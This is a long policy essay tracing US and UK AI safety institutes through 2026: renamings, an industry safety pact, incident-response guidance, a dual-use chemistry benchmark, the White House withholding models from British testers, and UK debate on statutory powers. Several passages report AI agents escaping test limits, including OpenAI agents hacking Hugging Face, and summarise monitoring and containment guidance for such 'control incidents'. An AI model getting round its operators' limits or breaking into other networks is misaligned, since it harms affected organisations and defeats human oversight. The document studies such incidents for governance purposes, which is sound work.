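Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the second renaming, which had nothing to do with the centre, to July 2025, when Trump complained at the launch of the AI Action Plan that he disliked calling anything artificial. Trump opened an online poll on alternatives on 19 September 2026, and three days later told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" from then on.

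He signed an order to that effect, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. The order directs the executive branch to use "SI" wherever the law permits and to "not acknowledge" the old term. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing one term with another. Within two weeks the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

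NIST adapted quickly. A topic page it put online in 2017, now titled *Super intelligence*, is marked as last edited on 30 September, the day after the order. It still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name.

There is no sign that the centre's duties changed. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he announced six functions, some of them new, but the 2026 order is about vocabulary, and the centre's work in October looks much like its work in August. The new vocabulary makes its documents harder to read, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, while the government now uses it for any AI. If the House bill passed in its June form, the centre would get "AI" back in its title, because a statute takes precedence over the order.

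### A pact among the companies

Also in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Six frontier developers joined what the White House calls its Accord on Super Intelligence (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). In early October, after a meeting with company leaders the week before, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

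Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such a body, which can fine or expel its members. It works as well as it does partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired, backs it. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether AI companies kept to the accord.

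The plan could shrink the centre's role, because an industry body backed by the president could take over its work of writing voluntary standards. Or it could give the centre a better role, because a body run by six competitors would need someone neutral to check its tests, and NIST has done similar work in other industries for more than a century.

### Incident guidance and a chemistry benchmark

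The centre was still producing work in October, when it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The guidance deals with what it calls a "control incident", in which an agent gets round its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This is another name for loss of control, and the centre had published nothing devoted to that subject since Lutnick took it over. The senators' letter suggests that the subject became urgent because OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal test in July and into another company's network without instructions to do so.

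Under the practices, companies should build technical controls, watch for unexpected activity, secure the monitoring itself, keep evidence, shut down an agent that misbehaves, and strengthen its containment before restarting it. The government also asked companies to notify it when an AI escapes. Three years earlier, President Biden's order had tried to make developers report to the government by law.

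On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly tested whether a model would refuse an openly harmful request.

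Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

DualChem is good evidence of continuity, because the partnership dates from February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and has lasted through two renamings. The government chose the subject, chemistry, and Lutnick later put it on his short list of "demonstrable risks". DualChem is weaker evidence of what the centre can do alone, because Scale built the test and announced the results. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same in other fields. With $10 million, the centre may have to work this way, but it then depends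 on the industry for tests as well as models.

The centre followed up in November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which introduces draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra help a model gives its user. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

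A senior Commerce Department official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would explain why Budd wrote to them in June. The invitation also means the White House was involved in running the centre from around the time of Burns's removal, well before anyone reported it.

Two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. The two spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The centre formally remains part of NIST.

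Critics told the Associated Press they feared political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such posts.

The fear that officials will withhold findings deserves more weight than the fear that they will change them. Nobody has pointed to a finding that officials changed, and changing one would require the staff who ran the test to keep quiet. Withholding one takes only an instruction, and this had already happened by November. It had also happened inside the Commerce Department, where the first results on DeepSeek's R1 went unpublished for months in 2025. The centre has always worked for political appointees, so it is not losing an independence it once had. The new appointees are closer to the president, though, and that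 autumn they were also asking American companies to keep new models from British testers.

Others expected the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June lend this view some support, since the people who decided what would happen to Anthropic's models were mostly at the White House and the testers were mostly elsewhere. But Fall attended meetings with those people that month, and it seems to have made little difference. Being close to the decision-makers helps only if they have to listen to the centre, and neither the June order nor the new reporting line requires them to.

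Company engineers may also talk less freely to a centre that answers to the officials who decide whether their model stays on sale. The testing agreements depend on those engineers being frank about the model's faults.

In November, Raman was still filling in as director while also running NIST, nearly four months after the department had promised a permanent appointment within weeks.

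## The White House holds new models back from British testers, September to October 2026

In autumn 2026, while the White House was taking closer control of the US centre, one of its offices asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute their new models until the American government had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped it. Most of what is known comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials.

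### Mythos 5.1 goes untested

Until then, the institute had unusually good access to new models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the UK Parliament's records.

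On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a cybersecurity and life sciences model with relaxed safeguards, and offered it only to approved organisations. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted it to the UK institute, although similar American organisations had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) was one of several articles that relayed the story.

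These accounts all relied on the Financial Times, so their number adds little evidence. But according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic's own announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, also acknowledged that the institute lacked access, so that much is settled. Kelly and Jones both claim that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, but this is less certain, because Politico reported in 2024 that the company had released Claude 3 without sharing it first.

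The Cabinet Office responded that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and "only last week" had tested another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In January, by contrast, the government had refused to give a running commentary on which models the institute received.

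According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the Financial Times' sources described concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. The public would then learn less too, because the Americans had published no full report on an American model since 2024, while the UK institute still published some of its findings.

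### What the White House asked for

According to Politico, the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. That spring, Howard Lutnick had invited the office's head, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the US centre, so the office was involved in running that centre when it restricted the British institute.

Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Since the story has sources in both governments, there is little reason to doubt that the White House made the request.

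The American official said the aim was to secure US systems before companies shared new models with partners. The official also gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies", and said Washington had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model".

The institute had tested Astra before its release three weeks earlier, which seems to contradict the word "every". Both can be true if American testers had gone first. The policy would then set the order of testing without shutting Britain out altogether.

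If a company releases a model as soon as the Americans finish testing it, the UK institute has no time to test it before release. The institute had less than a week with one Anthropic model in 2025, and Executive Order 14409 lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days before other partners. The institute can still test the released version, but too late for the company to fix flaws before release. In 2024 the two institutes avoided this problem by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together.

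The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking is most dangerous before defenders have patched their systems, and giving fewer people early access reduces the chance of a leak. But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told The Guardian in October that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, and keeping a model from British testers does not fix that weakness at the companies.

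### Which models, and what the companies did

Most reports referred only to "new models", but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story.

| Model | Launch | Did the UK institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | No, as its director acknowledged |
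| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Apparently not, but only Kelly's account names it |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Apparently not, but only Kelly's account names them |

Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as evidence. No public evidence beyond Kelly's account shows what OpenAI did with Sol and Luna. Both companies declined to comment, which spared them from annoying the British government by admitting compliance or the US government by denying it.

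It is unclear whether the White House's request led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House gave its order in September and that this prompted the restriction. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so the request would have had to come that day or earlier, and the other reports do not date it. The Financial Times described the choice as Anthropic's own. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Washington therefore probably had a say from the start in who got the model, whether or not it had yet made a formal request about the British.

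Google DeepMind's position is also unclear. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but The Telegraph's October story, as Butcher summarised it, listed DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could see again. The request may have covered more companies than Politico reported.

### Why a request was enough

The institute had no legal right to access any of these models. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told an MP in October 2025 that it tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (UK Parliament). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this.

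According to AISI, the two institutes had promised in 2024 to test models jointly and "share model access". A later technology agreement between the governments committed them to work together, and Anthropic had signed its non-binding memorandum with the British government in 2025. But none of these agreements obliged a company to refuse a request from its own government, and even the Bletchley statement of 2023 could be read as giving the US government priority.

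The companies also had recent reasons to take a White House request seriously. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which took two models offline within hours. A peer complained in the Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes' notice. Two weeks later the same cyber office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

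The June order had promised a voluntary process, but OpenAI's executives said at the time that none existed yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

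A company would therefore have risked a formal order by refusing the September request, but only disappointing British officials by agreeing to it. Anthropic had a further reason for caution because it was preparing for a public listing that AJ Bell reported could be worth $2 trillion. Investors would not have welcomed another sudden shutdown, though there is no evidence that this decided the matter.

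The language of security may also have made the request easier to justify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, connects American controls on access with a wider habit of treating AI models as military-style "capabilities", and notes that both institutes had moved from "safety" towards "security". Governments commonly keep security secrets even from allies, and a British body that tests for threats to national security would find it hard to argue that Washington has no legitimate interest in the subject.

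### The reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access. In a summary, Butcher credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan was due to argue in a London speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Narayan was also due to announce a new requirement for operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, which would not have given the institute a right to see models.

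In a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters took the reversal as a sign that the administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. It noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

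Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption itself may have been longer. The Telegraph's story appeared 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and in that period the two companies launched at least five models between them.

### Failure or quick recovery

Voluntary access arguably failed as soon as a stronger government objected. Critics of the institute had mostly worried that a company would refuse to share a model for its own reasons. Here the White House intervened, and neither the institute's reputation nor its good relations with the companies prevented it. At least one model went untested. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, had already argued over Mythos 5.1 that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped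 UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A more hopeful reading is that access recovered quickly because the companies and both governments valued the testing. It recovered without a law, a public quarrel or any known British concession. The institutes had tested Kimi K3 together in July, so their staff seem to have worked well enough together. The system never broke down completely, as the test of Astra shows.

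The evidence for this explanation is thin. Neither company said publicly that it wanted the British tests back, and the administration gave no reason for changing its mind. It may have valued the tests, or it may have finished its own reviews and seen little point in a dispute with an ally. The reports credit only one person with restoring access, the British minister Narayan, whose lobbying shows only that Britain valued the tests.

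I think the first reading explains more. Access did return quickly, but it returned because the White House allowed it, and the White House could withdraw it again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, also conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

This is a particular problem for a body meant to prepare for emergencies. The White House is most likely to withhold a model that alarms it, as it did in June, and British testers most need to see those models. The 40-day gap did little visible harm in a quiet autumn, but in a crisis British officials could lose access just when ministers were asking what the model could do.

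### What a British law could have changed

Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested instead that Britain would get American software sooner if it censored less speech online. The official's stated reasons don't support Byrne's explanation. Newton-Rex identified a real weakness, but a British testing law would have solved less of the problem than he implied.

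The most natural law would require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain. It would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the one model that the institute certainly missed, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. It could more easily have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models, if the companies wanted British customers for them.

Parliament could go further and require any developer that does business in Britain to submit its most capable models, wherever it sells them, and fine the British business of any company that didn't comply. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find such a law hardest to avoid. But if Washington formally banned the transfer of a model, an American company would have to break either British or American law. It would almost certainly obey the American government, which could shut it down at home, and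 might pull its products from Britain to avoid the fine.

A legal duty would have helped more against an informal request. Anthropic or OpenAI could have replied that British law required them to share the model, and the US government would have had to issue an order, find a legal basis for it and defend it. That would have been an obstacle, but not a high one, since the Commerce Department had done much the same in June.

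A weaker law, requiring companies to tell the government when and why they withhold a model from the institute, might have been more practical. American export controls would be less likely to stand in the way, because the company would hand over an explanation rather than the model. The law would not have got Mythos 5.1 tested, but ministers would have had an official answer about who decided to withhold it.

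Any compulsory scheme would also have carried a diplomatic risk. Since June 2025, the US centre's official functions had included resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, so a British law requiring access to American models might have turned the institute's closest partner into its opponent.

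## Britain debates giving its institute legal powers, 2024 to December 2026

When the White House held new models back from British testers in September 2026, no British law required the companies to share them. Labour had promised binding rules on frontier AI more than two years earlier.

### A promise without a bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that month, which listed the new government's planned bills, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and included no AI bill. They later told the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and that they would shortly consult on binding rules, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from SCL,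 a society for technology lawyers.

In the same reply, ministers promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing, a much smaller commitment. They wanted this to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and it would not necessarily have given the institute any power over companies.

Neither promise led to a bill. Ministers put off the legislation in early 2025, reportedly to avoid annoying the Trump administration. That July an MP asked Kyle, then technology secretary, whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. His junior minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government believed most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators.

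Under that approach, a medical regulator would check an AI tool that reads scans, and a financial regulator would check one that approves loans. This suits most products, but it does not cover a developer that has built a dangerous model and not yet sold it. The manifesto promise had been about developers. No bill had appeared when Keir Starmer left office in 2026, and the plans lapsed with his government.

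### A new home for the institute

Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and set up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, got a seat at the cabinet table and posts in both the new department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

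The institute now appears to work mainly with the Cabinet Office, which answered press questions about the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 and issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) jointly with the institute. But the institute's formal place in government is unclear. On 30 November, the footer of its web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed it as part of the abolished department.

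The reorganisation, which needed no vote in Parliament, did no visible harm to the testing, and being close to the prime minister may help.

MPs had trouble holding the institute to account that summer. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The institute then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. It gave evidence on 13 October. A statute could have required the institute to report to Parliament every year, and the failed American bill of 2024 would have set a similar requirement for the US institute.

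### Escaped agents and a rejected kill switch

Pressure for a law grew over the summer, after AI agents at several organisations did things their operators had not intended. In July, OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

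Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea within days. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use it elsewhere or another country developed a similar one, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

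That is a good argument about a model that helps foreign hackers, because they can attack Britain from abroad. It is weaker for a faulty system inside a British hospital or power company, where switching it off locally could prevent most of the damage.

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further by calling for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, subjects that the institute mostly does not test.

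Ministers did not rule out further AI regulation. A spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

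### The October clause

The first concrete proposal came through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which would require organisations that run essential services, such as energy, health and water, to manage cyber threats. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. One option was to have organisations identify and report near misses.

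A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece for the online magazine UnHerd, explained how it would work:

- **Who it covers.** The bill applies to critical suppliers as well as the organisations running essential services. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever in the world it is based. The same could apply to a system built on an open-weight model.
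- **What the government could do.** It could inspect AI companies, test their systems, and require developers to run tests of their own.
- **What happens to a company that refuses.** Politicians could impose sanctions.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose, to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can take broad powers for a limited purpose. Much would depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. Telecompaper reported that these rules and an industry consultation would come later.

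According to Smith, the powers would belong to the government, so the institute might do the testing for ministers or a regulator without becoming a regulator itself. The clause is also poorly suited to securing early access to models. A company becomes a critical supplier because an essential service depends on its product, and no British service depends on an unreleased model. Ministers might use their powers over a developer's older models to ask about the next one, but that is an indirect way to get the early access the institute needs.

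Smith's complaint about scrutiny was fair. The government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either house to examine it. Labour had promised to consult on binding AI rules, but the powers came before the consultation.

The debate continued despite the clause. In mid-November, MPs still considered the lack of powers over model access and release one of the gaps in British law, and in December the business secretary was still arguing against a legal duty to test models before release.

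### "Guardrails for growth"

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, makes the fullest British case for legal powers so far. Byrne chairs the committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. On 13 October it questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

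Ministers had delayed legislation partly for the sake of growth. The committee saw growth as a reason to legislate. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy and argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework and made recommendations on each. Four of them directly concern the institute's work.

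| Gap | Position in late 2026 | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Companies share models voluntarily and can stop | A duty to share, with a deadline |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The institute tests some models and certifies none | A compulsory outside check on what a company claims |
| Incident reporting | Developers have no general duty to tell the government | A duty to report, perhaps including near misses |
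| Power to stop a release | The government has no specific power | An order to restrict or halt a model |

The committee praised the institute but wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Better access would help least with the last problem, because the company's view prevails if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

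The committee wanted the government to protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its ability to attract talent. It also insisted that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. This suggests that the institute's scientists should not decide whether a model may go on sale, though they would supply much of the evidence.

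Incident reporting is the easiest of the four to introduce, because a company can report what happened without handing over a model, and the government does not first have to decide how much danger is too much. The power to stop a release requires that decision, and the first gap the committee identified was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Such a power would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledged that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction, and that open-weight models are difficult to control once anyone can download them.

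It therefore proposed combining targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### Would powers cost the institute its access?

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models, and thought that no country could pass such a law alone, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

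Reynolds worries that British businesses might not be able to buy a new model, or that the institute might not see it before release.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no AI statute, so the 7% must have had other causes, such as data protection law or commercial choices. The difference of four percentage points is a better guide to the effect a law like the EU's might have, though still a rough one, because the EU has other technology laws too. Britain is also a smaller market, so a company would give up less by leaving it. Even so, the figures are more consistent with occasional delays than with a general loss of access. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for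 AI sold in Britain.

The second loss is harder to measure. Officials fear that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, when developers could still fix them. If the institute's testers could also block a release, a company's lawyers would want to read every message its engineers sent them, and the engineers would volunteer less information.

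But the 17-day loss of access that autumn happened even though Britain had passed no law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a "delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with the leading developers and answering growing calls for regulation.

The institute's neutrality raises a similar problem. Regulators have to defend their decisions against lobbying and lawsuits, which could make scientists more cautious about what they publish. But a tester that needs companies' goodwill also has reason to be cautious, and some of those companies already help pay for the institute's research. Government advisers can also have ties to industry. Matt Clifford, who urged ministers in January 2025 to protect the institute's trusted relationship with AI companies, later took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He wrote that advice well before the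 appointment, but Onwurah objected to his plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, while working for Anthropic.

The institute also had a containment failure over the summer, during a test in which it deliberately gave an AI agent internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results. If the institute had been a regulator, it would have had to judge companies for similar failures, and another body would have had to review its own.

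The power to compel access is separate from the power to punish companies, and the same body does not need both. Britain's air accident investigators can by law enter a crash site, take wreckage and records, and question witnesses, but they cannot fine an airline. A different body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines and licenses pilots. Pilots can therefore talk to an investigator without talking to their licensing body, though they still have reasons to be careful about what they say.

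### Three designs

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the institute into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted something similar in 2024, with powers shared between the safety institute and existing regulators. Making the institute a regulator would give power to the people who understand the models best, and they could act directly on a worrying result. It would also do the most damage to informal cooperation. ControlAI presents the change as something the government had already promised, but this overstates the commitment. Ministers had promised a statutory footing to support voluntary work, and never said that the institute would become a regulator.

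A second option is to give the powers to a separate regulator that the institute advises. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' new oversight body could be that regulator. The institute would keep its scientific role, and the regulator would take the blame for unpopular decisions. Companies would still expect the regulator to learn whatever they told the testers, which may be why officials think even a new body would threaten access. Parliament could ban the institute from passing on what it learned, but then its advice would be useless to the regulator. A workable compromise might let the institute report serious dangers but keep ordinary technical conversations confidential.

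The most limited law would establish the institute by statute, require it to publish and report to Parliament, and require developers to share models with it. The institute could not stop a model's release, but ministers would learn what the model could do and could decide whether to seek further powers.

| Design | Could ministers abolish the institute alone? | Must companies share models? | Who could stop a release? | Risk to companies' candour |
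|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | Yes | No | Nobody | Low |
| Institute as regulator | No | Yes | The institute | High |
| Separate regulator | Depends on the act | Yes | The regulator | Medium |
| Law on existence and access only | No | Yes | Nobody, unless another law allows it | Fairly low |

The third design looks like the best first step for a body whose purpose is preparation. It would fix two weaknesses that became clear in 2025 and 2026: ministers can redirect the institute at will, and companies can withhold a model on request. It also fits the committee's view that elected politicians should decide which risks to accept. But the institute might still see a danger coming and be unable to stop it, and none of these laws could make an American company defy a formal order from its own government.

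### International principles first

The government has so far chosen none of these designs. In a written statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister described the summer's incidents and the research role of the institute, but promised it no new powers. The institute would supply evidence and expertise for the country's cyber-security framework. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build its ability to respond when AI agents cause harm.

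Narayan's own analysis nevertheless gave a reason for imposing rules on developers. He wrote that good controls and monitoring on the agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, while the organisations the agents affected had all met their countries' cyber-security standards. If so, tougher standards for hospitals and power companies would not have been enough, because the failures occurred where people were developing and testing the AI. He also said of the risks that "no country can address them alone".

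The minister returned to the subject in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws protecting children in mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for the government because the early inspectors could enter a mill and penalise its owner, while the institute's more than a hundred technical experts had no such law to enforce in 2026.

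On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and then made it public. The institute's directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. The institute needed no legal powers to give the prime minister this warning.

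Burnham responded mainly through diplomacy. In September he had already said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, and he planned to pursue common rules during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. On 30 November the prime minister's office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

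There is a reasonable case for that order. If the main economies adopted the same rules, a company could not avoid them by leaving Britain out of a launch, and Reynolds's worry about losing access would largely disappear. But the G20 includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, and either could refuse. Britain would also be asking other governments to accept incident disclosure and independent checks before fully requiring them at home.
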